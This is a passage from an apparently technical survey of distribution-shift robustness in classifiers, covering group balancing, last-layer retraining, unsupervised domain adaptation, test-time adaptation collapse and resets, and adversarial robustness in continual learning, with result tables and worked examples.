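Last-layer retraining can only reuse features that the network already has. Kirichenko and colleagues tried it on an ImageNet model that tends to classify objects by texture instead of shape. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21% to 34%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81%.

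### Balancing the data and choosing the settings

Idrissi and colleagues asked whether such methods beat simply balancing the data. They compared seven methods, including four that balance either the classes or the groups by reweighting or subsampling. Reweighting draws examples so that each class or group appears equally often in training. Subsampling discards examples until every class or group is the same size as the smallest.

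They tried 50 random combinations of settings per method and dataset. For each method, they chose the combination and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
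| Class reweighting | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Class subsampling | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Group reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Class reweighting needs no group labels for training, yet it beats JTT on average and is faster, at 39 minutes per epoch compared with 74. Group subsampling takes five minutes and is within two points of Group DRO. On Waterbirds it had the best result with 224 training images, though the network was pretrained on ImageNet.

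Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, it averages 81.3%, compared with 82.2% for group subsampling. Only 7% of MultiNLI's training examples contain a negation, so the spurious cue is useless for most of them. The model therefore has to learn much more about language, but group subsampling discards over 95% of the training examples. Sagawa and colleagues had also found a large gap on MultiNLI, with 77.7% for Group DRO and 64.8% for sampling the groups equally.

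Ordinary training did far better here than in the other papers, which report 41% to 48% for it on CelebA with standard settings or less extensive tuning. The likely reason is a wider search over settings, so some of the gains in those papers may reflect a poorly tuned baseline. CelebA's test set also has only 180 blond men, so one percentage point for that group is fewer than two photographs, and small differences between methods mean little.

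This tuning depends on group labels in the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell sharply for every method:

| Method | With group labels in validation | Without them | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
| JTT | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 |
| Class reweighting | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
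| Class subsampling | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 |

Every drop is larger than the seven-point gap between ordinary training and Group DRO in the first column. Group labels are therefore more useful for choosing settings than for training. With no group labels at any stage, JTT does worse than ordinary training, and class reweighting is the best of the four usable methods.

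Group subsampling depends least on careful tuning. It lost 1.5 points when the choice was limited to models with weak regularisation and no early stopping, while the other methods lost between 6.5 and 12.

### When class balancing fails

Without group labels, a user cannot tell when to stop training to maximize worst-group accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues therefore trained networks to the end with standard settings. They compared class subsampling with two ways of making rare classes count more: upsampling, which is Idrissi and colleagues' class reweighting, and upweighting, which multiplies the loss on the rare class. On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling and upweighting improved worst-group accuracy at first, but it then collapsed and ended no better than without balancing.

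They attribute the collapse to overfitting on blond men, the rare group within the rare class. CelebA has 24,267 blond and 138,503 non-blond training images. With upsampling, half of the images drawn show blond people, so over 20 epochs the network sees each of the 1,387 photographs of blond men about 67 times instead of 20. It can memorise these photographs without learning to recognise other blond men.

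Class subsampling avoids this repetition, but whether it helps depends on which groups lose images. The following counts show the expected effect on both datasets:

| Dataset and group | Before | After class subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, non-blond women | 71,629 | about 12,550 |
| CelebA, non-blond men | 66,874 | about 11,717 |
| CelebA, blond women | 22,880 | 22,880 |
| CelebA, blond men | 1,387 | 1,387 |
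| Waterbirds, landbirds on land | 3,498 | about 1,057 |
| Waterbirds, landbirds on water | 184 | about 56 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,057 |

In CelebA, subsampling keeps all the blond men because this rare group belongs to the smaller class. Their share of the men rises from 2% to 11%, which makes "man" a less reliable cue for "not blond". Subsampling gave the best result on this dataset, with 74.1% worst-group accuracy.

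In Waterbirds, the larger class, landbirds, includes a rare group of 184 images with water backgrounds. Subsampling the class removes about 128 of them. Landbirds then make up 5% of the images with a water background, down from 15%, so water becomes a more reliable cue for "waterbird". Subsampling lowered worst-group accuracy on this dataset.

LaBonte and colleagues propose a mixture of the two methods, which first discards part of the larger class and then upsamples the smaller one to balance them. On Waterbirds, the best ratio after the first step was two landbirds to one waterbird. This keeps about 111 landbirds on water, and each waterbird appears twice as often as each landbird instead of 3.3 times as often. The mixture reached 81.1%, compared with 79.9% for upsampling alone. It was also the best method on CivilComments, reaching 77.6% at a ratio of three to one. On CelebA it reduced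 the collapse but did not beat subsampling.

Group labels made little difference to the choice of method and ratio. LaBonte and colleagues compared selection by worst-group accuracy on the validation set with selection by worst-class accuracy, which needs only class labels, and both led to the same choice on all three datasets. This is consistent with the large drops that Idrissi and colleagues found, because they selected by average accuracy and also used it to choose the learning rate, regularisation and stopping point. Worst-class accuracy is a better substitute than average accuracy when group labels are missing, but so far the evidence covers only the choice of balancing method.

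Balancing also affects whether larger networks help. Among networks that fit all their training data, larger pretrained ones improved worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points, but only with a suitable balancing method. On imbalanced data or with an unsuitable method, larger networks left worst-group accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

### Last-layer retraining without group labels

Class balancing can also replace group balancing when only the last layer is retrained. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) retrained that layer on held-out data, sampling each class equally often. Across the four datasets, this achieved on average 94% of the worst-group accuracy of group-balanced retraining.

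On Waterbirds, class balancing did about as well as group balancing (92.6% and 92.4%), but the held-out images of each class in that dataset are already split evenly between the backgrounds. On CelebA, where the held-out groups are as unequal as the training groups, class balancing scored 73.7% and group balancing 87.0%.

A simpler version needs no extra data and no group labels at any stage. It trains the network on a random 95% of the training set and retrains the last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes both times. Compared with class-balanced training on the whole set, this raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, with no tuning. It lowered accuracy on MultiNLI, perhaps because the network needed the held-out 5% to learn the task. The groups are as imbalanced in the 5% as in the 95%, and the paper does not explain why the split helps.

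To find more examples from rare groups, the 2023 paper compares the finished network with a copy saved early in training. It selects the held-out examples on which the two networks' predictions differ most, has a person label their classes and fine-tunes the last layer on them. As few as 20 labels can be enough. On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 73.7% to 83.9%, though the method also used a small group-labelled set to choose its settings.

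Disagreement between the early and late networks can reveal rare examples whichever of the two relies more on the spurious cue. By contrast, JTT's list of mistakes assumes that a network does badly on rare groups early in training and improves later. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell during training, so early mistakes identified the rare groups poorly.

### Weighting examples by their influence

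A small group-labelled set can also guide the use of a larger set without group labels. In *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a network on one part of the larger set and freeze all but the last layer. They then weight the examples in the other part so that retraining the last layer on the weighted examples lowers the worst-group loss on the group-labelled set.

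Retraining the layer separately for every possible weight would take far too long, so they estimate the effect with an influence function:

influence of example i = − ∇L_target · H⁻¹ · ∇L_i

∇L_target is the gradient of the loss on a group in the labelled set, ∇L_i is the gradient of the loss on example i, and H measures the curvature of the training loss. A negative influence means that giving the example more weight would lower the group's loss.

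Suppose the last layer had a single weight, the group's gradient were 0.6 and the curvature were 2. An example with a gradient of 0.3 has an influence of −0.6 × 0.3 / 2 = −0.09, so the method gives it more weight. An example with a gradient of −0.4 has an influence of +0.12, so it gets less weight. The method combines these values across groups, giving more importance to groups with high error rates, then retrains the layer and repeats.

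Computing H⁻¹ is usually impractical for a whole network but takes little compute for the last layer. With suitable regularisation, retraining this layer also has a single best solution, which the formula requires.

Qiao and colleagues report an average gain of one percentage point over the best earlier method that uses the same number of group labels. This is a small gain for a more complicated procedure, particularly when test groups are as small as CelebA's 180 blond men.

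### Shifts inside a rare group

All the methods so far treat the training examples of a group as representative of that group. This is risky for a group as small as waterbirds on land, which has only 56 training examples. If most of those birds happened to stand on sand, for example, a model could do well on them and still fail on waterbirds in a forest.

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, extend Group DRO to cover such changes. Their objective allows the features of every example to move by a limited distance in the direction that raises the loss, and then minimises the loss of the worst group. This resembles adversarial training, except that the changes apply to the network's internal features instead of the pixels. The permitted distance for group g is

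ε_g = ε / √n_g

so smaller groups get more protection. On Waterbirds, the distance for waterbirds on land is almost eight times that for landbirds on land.

Jo and colleagues tested their method on standard datasets, divided so that the rare group's training examples differed from its test examples. They report that it remained accurate while existing robust methods failed. Like Group DRO, the method needs group labels for the training data, so it addresses a shortage of examples but not of group labels.

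### Inferring the groups

Jo and colleagues also review methods that infer the groups. Many of them, like SSA, guess which group each training example belongs to and then apply Group DRO or a similar method. Some look for examples with a high loss, as JTT does, and others cluster the network's features or compare the training set with a reference dataset.

Inferring groups reduces the need for group labels mainly during training. The table shows where each method in this section needs group labels. All the methods also need class labels for their training data, although the disagreement method needs only a few for the held-out examples.

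| Method | Group labels needed |
|---|---|
| Group DRO, group reweighting, group subsampling | All training data, plus a validation set for choosing settings |
| Group DRO with shifts inside groups | All training data |
| SSA | A small set, for inferring the other group labels and choosing settings |
| Last-layer retraining, group-balanced | A small set, for training the last layer and choosing settings |
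| Influence-based reweighting | A small set, for setting the weights of other examples |
| JTT, last-layer fine-tuning on disagreements | None for training, but a small set for choosing settings |
| Class reweighting, class subsampling, mixture | None for training; worst-class accuracy may replace them for choosing settings |
| Last-layer retraining on a 95%/5% split | None |

Labelling groups, even in a small set of examples, requires knowing which spurious feature to label. Liu and colleagues point out that this may be hard in practice, and most of the evidence comes from datasets whose spurious feature was known in advance. Users who cannot identify the feature may still have unlabelled data from the place where they will use the model, which allows a different kind of correction.

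## Unlabelled data and test-time adaptation under distribution shift

A hospital that buys a tumour detector usually has thousands of its own slides but no labels for them. Developers can use such data to learn how the target domain, where the model will be used, differs from the source domains that supplied its labelled training data. They can train the model on the unlabelled data before deployment, or let it adapt to its inputs as they arrive.

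### Unlabelled data before deployment

Domain-invariant training penalises differences between the features of source and target images. CORAL compares the means and covariances of the two sets of features. DANN trains a second classifier to distinguish source from target features, and penalises the main network when that classifier succeeds.

Self-training assigns pseudo-labels to the target images, as in adversarial training with unlabelled data. The Pseudo-Label method updates these labels with every batch. FixMatch labels a lightly altered copy of each image and trains the network to predict the same label for a heavily altered copy. Noisy Student fully trains a teacher network before training a student on the teacher's labels.

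SwAV pretrains the network on the unlabelled data with self-supervision, then fine-tunes it on the labelled source data. During pretraining, the network learns to assign altered copies of an image to the same cluster.

In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets and tested these methods. The update, WILDS 2.0, includes iWildCam (animal species at new camera traps), FMoW (land use in later satellite images), Camelyon17 (tumours at a new hospital) and PovertyMap (wealth in new countries). The table gives results on the target domains. The iWildCam score is macro F1, which penalises both missed animals and false identifications and weights every species equally. The FMoW score is accuracy in the worst region, and the PovertyMap score is the correlation between predicted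 and true wealth.

| Training | iWildCam | FMoW | Camelyon17 | PovertyMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data only | 32.2 | 34.8% | 82.0% | 0.49 |
| CORAL | 27.9 | 34.1% | 77.9% | 0.36 |
| DANN | 31.9 | 34.6% | 68.4% | 0.33 |
| Pseudo-Label | 30.3 | 33.7% | 67.7% | – |
| FixMatch | 31.0 | 32.1% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| Noisy Student | 32.1 | 37.8% | 86.7% | 0.42 |
| SwAV | 29.0 | 36.3% | 91.4% | 0.45 |
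| True labels for the extra images | 44.0 | 58.7% | – | – |

Only Noisy Student and SwAV helped, and only on FMoW and Camelyon17. On the other four datasets, which cover wheat fields, molecules, online comments and product reviews, no method clearly beat training on the labelled data alone. Even on Camelyon17, ordinary image augmentation had already raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%, a larger gain than any method got from the unlabelled slides. The last row shows the extra images contain a lot of useful information that the methods fail to extract without labels.

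Faulty implementation probably isn't the cause, because every method except CORAL beat ordinary training on a standard test of adapting from photographs to sketches. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that FixMatch is hurt by updating its pseudo-labels starting with the first batch, when the network is still poor. On iWildCam, the unlabelled images also came from different cameras than the test images.

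Yue, Zhang and Sun (2023), in *Make the U in UDA Matter*, attribute the failures of feature matching and self-training to spurious correlations. For example, zeros might be dark and ones light in the source data, but the reverse in the target data. A network can then match the two sets of features perfectly by pairing source zeros with target ones, and self-training will produce confident but wrong pseudo-labels. Their method, ICON, first clusters the target images without using source labels, then trains a classifier that fits both the source labels and these clusters. It led the WILDS 2.0 leaderboard in late 2023. ICON fails if the target images cluster by colour instead of by digit.

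Matching feature distributions can also do harm when class proportions change. In the earlier example, a disease affects 1% of patients at a clinic and 20% at a specialist hospital. If the features have the same distribution in both places, only 1% of the hospital's patients can have features typical of the disease, so the classifier must label at least 19 of every 20 sick patients there as healthy.

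Larger pretrained networks have raised scores but have not made these methods reliable. Gardès, Yi and colleagues (*Who Needs Labels?*, 2026) started from DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer with about 300 million parameters. Domain adaptation with unlabelled target images still helped on FMoW and hurt on iWildCam, compared with fine-tuning on the labelled data.

Their own method, FINO, uses metadata supplied with the images. It trains the features to reflect useful metadata, such as the region of a satellite image, and to leave out misleading metadata, such as the time of day of a wildlife photograph. A small classifier trained on the frozen features scored 52.9 on iWildCam and 53.3 on FMoW. FINO used no unlabelled target images, so knowing which differences to ignore may help more than having images from the target domain.

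*Proposal2Adapter* (2026) adapts a CLIP model to each new domain at deployment, using a few images. It reached 39.2 on iWildCam, compared with 35.2 for ordinary fine-tuning of the same model.

### Test-time adaptation, step by step

Test-time adaptation updates a finished model on the inputs it receives, without labels and usually without the original training data. Many methods build on Tent, which adjusts a network's batch normalisation layers. Such a layer rescales each feature x:

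z = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

In ordinary use, μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation from training, and γ and β are learned weights. Tent works as follows:

1. A batch of unlabelled images arrives.
2. Each layer replaces the stored μ and σ with the mean and standard deviation of this batch.
3. The network predicts a probability p_k for each class k. Tent computes the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ p_k log p_k, which is low when the network is confident.
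4. One gradient step changes every γ and β to lower the average entropy. All other weights stay fixed.
5. The changed network receives the next batch.

Step 2 corrects for changes that affect all images alike, such as fog that lowers contrast. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) reports that this step alone raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 17.3% to 27.9%.

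Step 4 is riskier because it makes the network more confident in its wrong predictions as well as its right ones. The objective does not prevent the network from giving every image the same label with full confidence, since this also reduces entropy to its minimum of zero.

### When one class dominates a batch

Suppose a network separates classes A and B by the sign of one feature, which averages +1 for A and −1 for B. A new camera adds 3 to every value, so the averages become 4 and 2. The mean of a balanced batch is then 3, so subtracting it restores the original values.

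Now suppose a batch has nine images of A (three each at 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5) and one image of B at 2.0, so the mean is 3.8. Subtracting the mean puts the three lowest images of A at −0.3, so the network assigns them to B. In a balanced batch, they would have been at +0.5 and classified correctly.

The confidence objective fails even if the mean is right. Suppose every image of A has a score of +1, every image of B has a score of −1, and adaptation changes only β, which is added to all scores. If p is the predicted probability of A, lowering the entropy of the prediction for an image with score s pushes β by s · p(1 − p). The push is +0.197 for an image of A and −0.197 for an image of B.

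In a balanced batch these pushes cancel. With nine images of A and one of B, the average push is +0.157. At a step size of 0.1, β passes 1 after about 55 such batches, and the network then labels images of B as A. From that point the images of B also push β upwards, because their scores have become positive. Unlike the wrong mean, which affects only one batch, the change in β carries over to all later batches.

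Real streams often contain such batches. A camera trap may photograph the same herd for an hour, and a car's camera records few pedestrians on a motorway. In *GoTTA be Diverse*, Alhuwaider, Alsaedy and colleagues (2026) simulated this with corrupted CIFAR-10 images that arrived in runs of the same class. The unadapted network had 56.5% accuracy, and re-estimating the normalisation statistics from each batch lowered it to 24.8%.

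Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, express the loss of information as a smaller effective batch size. They assume that the dependence between inputs i steps apart is at most ϱⁱ, for some ϱ between 0 and 1. A batch of B inputs is then guaranteed to be worth only

B / C, where C = 1 + 4√ϱ / (1 − √ϱ)

independent inputs. At ϱ = 0.25, C is 5, so a batch of 64 is worth about 13. Their analysis also requires the gradient of the unsupervised objective to point roughly the same way as the gradient of the true loss. In the two-class example, this condition fails once the network has begun to label images of B as A.

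### Collapse on long streams

Early tests of test-time adaptation were short, and many restored the original model before each new type of corruption. Press and colleagues built CCC, a benchmark with 7.5 million images per run, ten times as many as the usual test, CIN-C. Each image has two corruptions, one fading out while the other fades in, which is a simple form of drift (a distribution shift that continues over time). CCC has three difficulty levels, all with balanced classes.

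Press and colleagues consider a method collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted model. The table gives some of their results for a ResNet-50.

| Method | CIN-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
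| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

CoTTA and ETA looked safe on the short test but collapsed on the long one. CoTTA collapsed even though it restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step. Re-estimating only the statistics did not cause collapse, because errors cannot build up when no weights change.

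Among the leading methods that update weights, only EATA did not collapse. Like ETA, it skips uncertain and repetitive inputs, but it also penalises changes to the original weights. With a vision transformer, however, EATA's accuracy on CCC-Medium was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model.

RDumb is ETA with all weights reset to their original values every 1,000 batches. With the ResNet-50, it had the best average accuracy on every benchmark. With other networks on CCC-Medium, it either beat EATA or came within half a point of it. The more elaborate safeguards therefore achieved little more than regular resets did.

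### When and what to reset

A fixed schedule sometimes discards useful adaptation and sometimes lets errors accumulate for too long. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset the model when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. Their method, ASR, averages the class scores over a batch, turns them into probabilities p̂ and computes

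C = Σ p̂_k log p̂_k

With 1,000 classes, C ranges from −6.9 when all classes are equally likely to 0 when only one remains. ASR performs a reset when C exceeds its moving average. It restores only the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin, and restores more layers when the excess is larger. A further term pulls weights that were important earlier in the stream back towards their accumulated values.

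Lim and colleagues added ASR to ROID, a recent adaptation method. On CCC-Hard, accuracy was 12.5% for ROID alone, 15.4% with periodic resets and 22.2% with ASR. On CCC's easier levels, ASR gained only one to three points. In one CCC-Hard run, replacing partial resets with full ones lowered accuracy from 21.4% to 16.0%, so it matters which parts of the model are reset, as well as when.

Their rerun of EATA reached only 0.8% accuracy on CCC-Hard, compared with 1.3% for the unadapted model and the 8.7% that Press and colleagues had measured for EATA. So even EATA, the only method that held up in the 2023 study, is not reliably safe.

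Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, looks for sudden changes in the stream instead. One version tracks the mean and standard deviation of prediction entropy, and resets the model when the entropy is more than 2.5 standard deviations from its mean. On CCC-Medium, this raised accuracy from 41.6% with periodic resets to 44.2%. The gain was 5.7 points when the corruptions changed fastest, but only 0.5 points at the slowest rate. Partial resets, which moved all weights part of the way back, barely improved on periodic resets.

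A real run of one class can trigger a reset because it looks like collapse. ASR's moving average rises when the stream is imbalanced, which should prevent constant resets. Lim and colleagues also found that some false alarms helped. Mishra warns that the entropy signal may be unreliable under severe class imbalance, but tested only on balanced classes.

### Balanced memories

A small memory of earlier test images can balance the batches before the model adapts to them. In *BP-TTA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sort each incoming batch by pseudo-label. They keep only the most confidently labelled images of over-represented classes and add images from the memory to the other classes. Recent images with confident labels get priority in the memory. The method also keeps a running prototype of each class, like those in few-shot classifiers, and pulls confidently labelled images towards it.

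They tested on streams that combined 15 successive corruptions with classes arriving in runs. Converted from error rates to accuracies, the results were:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.5% | 53.6% | 18.1% |
| Tent | 15.7% | 3.0% | 6.9% |
| CoTTA | 18.9% | 18.7% | 0.6% |
| EATA | 24.8% | 20.3% | 25.6% |
| RoTTA | 75.1% | 61.5% | 31.4% |
| BP-TTA | 78.2% | 63.4% | 33.2% |

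Like BP-TTA, the earlier method RoTTA uses a balanced memory. Both improved on the unadapted model throughout, while methods designed for balanced streams often did much worse than no adaptation. Balancing accounts for most of BP-TTA's gain. On CIFAR-10-C, balancing alone reached 74.4%, while the prototypes alone reached 49.1% because an imbalanced stream distorts them.

A balanced memory is less useful if it holds near-copies of the same image. Alhuwaider and colleagues reject an image if its predicted probabilities are almost identical to those of a stored image of the same class. They tested this and other kinds of memory with several adaptation methods on the CIFAR-10 stream described above. With room for 32 images, their memory gave the best result, 76.1% accuracy, when it was used only to re-estimate the normalisation statistics. The best memory that balanced only the classes gave 72.5%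 when used in the same way. With room for 64, both reached about 76.5%.

A memory that kept the latest 32 images reached 72.6%, which is hard to explain because it should be as imbalanced as the stream. Tent, CoTTA and EATA stayed below 25% whichever memory they used.

### Controlling the pseudo-label proportions

*Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) introduces SCALAR, which balances the predicted labels instead of the images. SCALAR stores the last 1,024 predictions and rescales them until each class has its target share of the total probability. The model then adapts to the rescaled predictions. The target shares are equal unless the user specifies others.

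For example, suppose there are two classes, A and B, and four stored predictions give A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The totals are 3.2 for A and 0.8 for B, and the target is 2 each. SCALAR multiplies the probabilities of A by 2/3.2 and those of B by 2/0.8, then rescales each prediction to add up to 1. The probabilities of A become 0.69, 0.69, 0.50 and 0.27, so the label of the least certain image changes from A to B. SCALAR repeats this rescaling five times.

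Amar and Lindenbaum tested SCALAR on ImageNet-C with corruptions and class proportions changing together. In the fixed version, each corruption had 50 head classes with 100 images each and 950 tail classes with one each, a ratio of 100:1. The head classes changed with each corruption. In the dynamic version, the ratio also varied, from 25:1 to 250:1.

| Stream and method | Learning rate | Accuracy without SCALAR | Accuracy with SCALAR | Collapsed runs, without and with |
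|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100:1, teacher–student | Low | 52.5% | 50.9% | – |
| 100:1, teacher–student | Medium | 51.7% | 57.1% | – |
| 100:1, teacher–student | High | 13.2% | 51.9% | 2 of 3, 0 of 3 |
| 25:1 to 250:1, EATA | Low | 49.2% | 50.4% | 0 of 3, 0 of 3 |
| 25:1 to 250:1, EATA | High | 23.0% | 43.0% | 4 of 8, 0 of 8 |

SCALAR prevented every collapse but made little difference when adaptation was already stable. EATA was more accurate with a low learning rate and no SCALAR than with a high rate and SCALAR, so a low rate is the first thing to try. But a user without labels may not know which rate is safe, and *Remembering by Reconstructing* (2026) describes test-time methods as often highly sensitive to their settings.

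These runs of EATA omitted its penalty on weight changes, which makes them equivalent to the weaker ETA. The head classes also made up about 84% of the images, so average accuracy is a poor measure of accuracy on the rare classes.

Equal target shares can reduce accuracy when some classes never appear. In a stream with only 50 of the 1,000 classes, EATA with a cautious learning rate reached 55.8% accuracy on its fifth pass through the data. Using equal shares lowered this to 51.3%, while using the true shares raised it to 57.4%.

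### Tests that combined drift and imbalance

Some of these defences have faced drift only on balanced data:

| Method | Drift | Imbalance in the same stream |
|---|---|---|
| RDumb, RDumb++ | Gradually changing corruptions | None |
| ASR | Successive corruptions | Classes in runs |
| BP-TTA | Successive corruptions; photographs, paintings and clip art | Classes in runs |
| Diverse memories | Successive corruptions | Classes in runs |
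| SCALAR | Successive corruptions | Head-to-tail ratios of 100:1 and 25:1 to 250:1 |

ASR's combined test was probably too mild. All the methods that Lim and colleagues compared had nearly the same accuracy on this stream as on the balanced one, whereas runs of a single class in the CIFAR-10 tests greatly reduced the accuracy of several methods. Lim and colleagues report that ASR also remained accurate under stronger imbalance.

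A memory can restore the balance between classes that arrive in runs, because a class missing from one batch may fill a later one. But it cannot supply varied examples of a class that has hardly appeared, and only SCALAR's tests included classes that were rare throughout the stream.

### Correcting predictions instead of weights

If only the class proportions have changed, the model's weights may not need updating. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) calls this label shift and gives medical screening and fraud detection as examples. When the new proportions are known, Bayes' rule corrects the predictions by multiplying each class's predicted probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

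Suppose the clinic's model gives a patient a 10% chance of having the disease. The disease affects 1% of patients at the clinic but 20% at the specialist hospital, so the probability of disease is multiplied by 20 and the probability of being healthy by 0.8/0.99. Rescaling the two results to sum to 1 gives a corrected chance of 73%. This assumes the original probabilities were accurate and sick patients look the same in both places. In practice the new proportions are often unknown, and estimating them from the model's own predictions again risks reinforcing its errors.

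The order of the inputs can also be used to correct predictions. In *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation*, Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues (2026) estimate how often each class follows another or itself in the stream, then multiply the model's probability for each class by how likely that class is to come next. For example, suppose the last photograph certainly showed a deer, and a deer is followed by another deer 90% of the time and by a coyote 10% of the time. If the model gives the next photograph a 40% chance of being a deer and 60% of being a coyote, the products are 0.36 and 0.06. Dividing 0.36 by their sum gives a corrected 86% chance of a deer.

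Runs of test inputs from one class mislead Tent, but this method uses them as evidence. The network cannot collapse because its weights never change, though a wrong expectation about the next class can still cause a wrong prediction. An optional check reverts to the model's own predictions when the order of the inputs carries no information.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on real streams from camera traps, motion sensors, sleep recordings and social media. It raised accuracy by an average of 1.5 points, while Tent with frequent resets gained 0.5 points.

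## Keeping robustness while learning new classes

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to new conditions but cannot teach it new classes. When a wildlife camera is moved to another region, it photographs species the model has never seen, and someone has to train the model on them, often without the original training images. In class-incremental tests, such as Split CIFAR-10, the first section's example with five tasks, the network must tell all the classes apart at the end. In the easier task-incremental version, the tester specifies which task each image belongs to, so the network only chooses between two classes.

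Mi, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, measured how much this reduces robustness. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 with perturbations of up to 8/255, either on all of CIFAR-10 at once or on one task at a time, with different numbers of earlier images in a replay buffer. They tested robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack.

| Training | Stored images | Class-incremental, clean | Class-incremental, robust | Task-incremental, clean | Task-incremental, robust |
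|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes at once | – | 79.3% | 50.9% | 94.8% | 74.6% |
| One task at a time | 0 | 19.3% | 15.7% | 65.3% | 27.7% |
| One task at a time | 200 | 28.2% | 17.9% | 84.5% | 44.3% |
| One task at a time | 5,120 | 61.9% | 27.3% | 91.2% | 56.6% |

The largest buffer holds about a tenth of the training set. In the class-incremental test, it preserves 78% of the clean accuracy of joint training but only 54% of the robust accuracy.

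Adversarial training also makes the network forget clean images faster. With 200 stored images, it lowered clean accuracy by 20.6 points in the class-incremental test, compared with 12.5 points when all classes were available at once.

### How new classes push out old ones

Cross-entropy training lowers the score of every wrong class in proportion to the probability that the network gives that class. In a new task, the old classes are wrong for every new image, so their scores keep falling.

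Training on attacked images makes the scores of old classes fall faster. Suppose a network that knows aeroplanes and cars is now learning birds and cats. For a clean image of a bird, its scores are 2 for bird and 0 for the other three classes, so aeroplane gets a probability of 0.10. An attack lowers the bird score to 1 and raises the aeroplane score to 1, which increases the probability of aeroplane to 0.37. Training on the attacked image therefore pushes the aeroplane score down almost four times as hard as training on the clean one. Early in a task, the network knows the old classes much better than the new ones, so attacks on images of new classes often shift the prediction towards an old class.

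Stored images have the opposite effect. An attack on a stored aeroplane image may raise its bird score. Training then lowers that score, which protects the old class. But a small buffer holds too few of these images to restore the balance.

Lower scores for old classes explain only part of the drop in robust accuracy. In the task-incremental test, the network compares only classes from the same task, so lowering all the old scores equally would not reduce accuracy. Robust accuracy without a buffer still fell from 74.6% to 27.7%, which is worse than guessing between two classes. The network's response to small changes in old images must therefore have changed too.

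Distillation, a common remedy for forgetting, can conflict with adversarial training. It keeps a copy of the network from before the new task and trains the current network to give the same old-class scores as the copy. Cho and colleagues, whose work on incremental learning was mentioned in the first section, point out that the distillation and classification losses pull these scores in different directions. If an attack has raised the aeroplane score of a bird image, the classification loss pushes that score down while the distillation loss keeps it where it is. Cho and colleagues tried three forms of adversarial distillation on Split CIFAR-10 without stored images, and none did noticeably better than plain adversarial training.

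Mi and colleagues reduce how much training lowers the scores of old classes. They use the same score correction as balanced softmax, plus a constant that the user can tune. With 5,000 bird images and 100 stored aeroplane images, the correction without the constant lowers the aeroplane score by 3.9 relative to the bird score during training. In the example above, the attacked bird's probability of being an aeroplane drops from 0.37 to 0.014, so training hardly lowers the aeroplane score. Combined with a new rule for choosing which images to store, this method increased accuracy under attack by up to 8.13%.

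### Measuring lost robustness

Robust backward transfer (R-BWT) measures how much robustness the network loses on earlier tasks:

R-BWT = average over t = 1, …, T − 1 of ( A(T, t) − A(t, t) )

T is the number of tasks, and A(i, j) is the robust accuracy on task j after the network learns task i. The last task is left out because there is no later training that could make the network forget it.

For example, suppose a network has 80% robust accuracy on its first task right after learning it, and 70% on its second. After it learns a third task, these figures are 30% and 50%. The changes are −50 and −20 points, so R-BWT, their average, is −35.

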